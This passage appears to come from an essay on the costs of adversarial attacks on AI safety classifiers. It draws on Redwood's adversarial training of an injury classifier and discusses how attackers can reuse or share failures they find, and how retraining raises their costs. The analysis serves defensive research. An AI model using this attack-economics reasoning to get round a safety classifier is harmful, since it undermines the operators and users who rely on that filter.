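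Attackers can benefit from better models too. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to train a language model to find failures. If software can now do this search, the resources that matter are computing time and queries, and doubling the human effort required may no longer hinder attackers much.

### Paying once or paying every time

An attacker here may be able to spread the cost of a search over many uses, like the spammer who reuses one successful message. At a wage of $30 an hour, Redwood's training raised the cost of finding a failure from $6.50 to $13. That adds $6.50 per success for an attacker who needs a new failure each time, but less than a cent per use for one who can use the same failure 1,000 times. By contrast, a fraudster has to buy another $20 bank card once a bank blocks the first.

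Redwood's averages may already include some of this saving, because each contractor attacked the same classifier for a whole day and could learn tricks that worked on it. Attackers can also share what they learn, so one person's search can serve a whole group. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

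The defender can limit this reuse by retraining the classifier. Redwood's final classifier was robust to the examples that contractors had written against earlier versions, so an attacker who had saved those examples would have had to find new ones. Examples written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. This suggests that most of the remaining failures were old ones that training hadn't fixed, rather than new ones it had created.

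Retraining also takes the defender's time. About 3,000 of the examples written with the tool contained real injuries. If each took at least 13 minutes, the contractors spent about 650 hours on that round alone. After retraining, an attacker with the same tool needed 13 minutes longer to find each new failure. Attackers would have to find about 3,000 new failures before their extra time matched the contractors' time, and they may never need that many if they share or reuse the ones they find.
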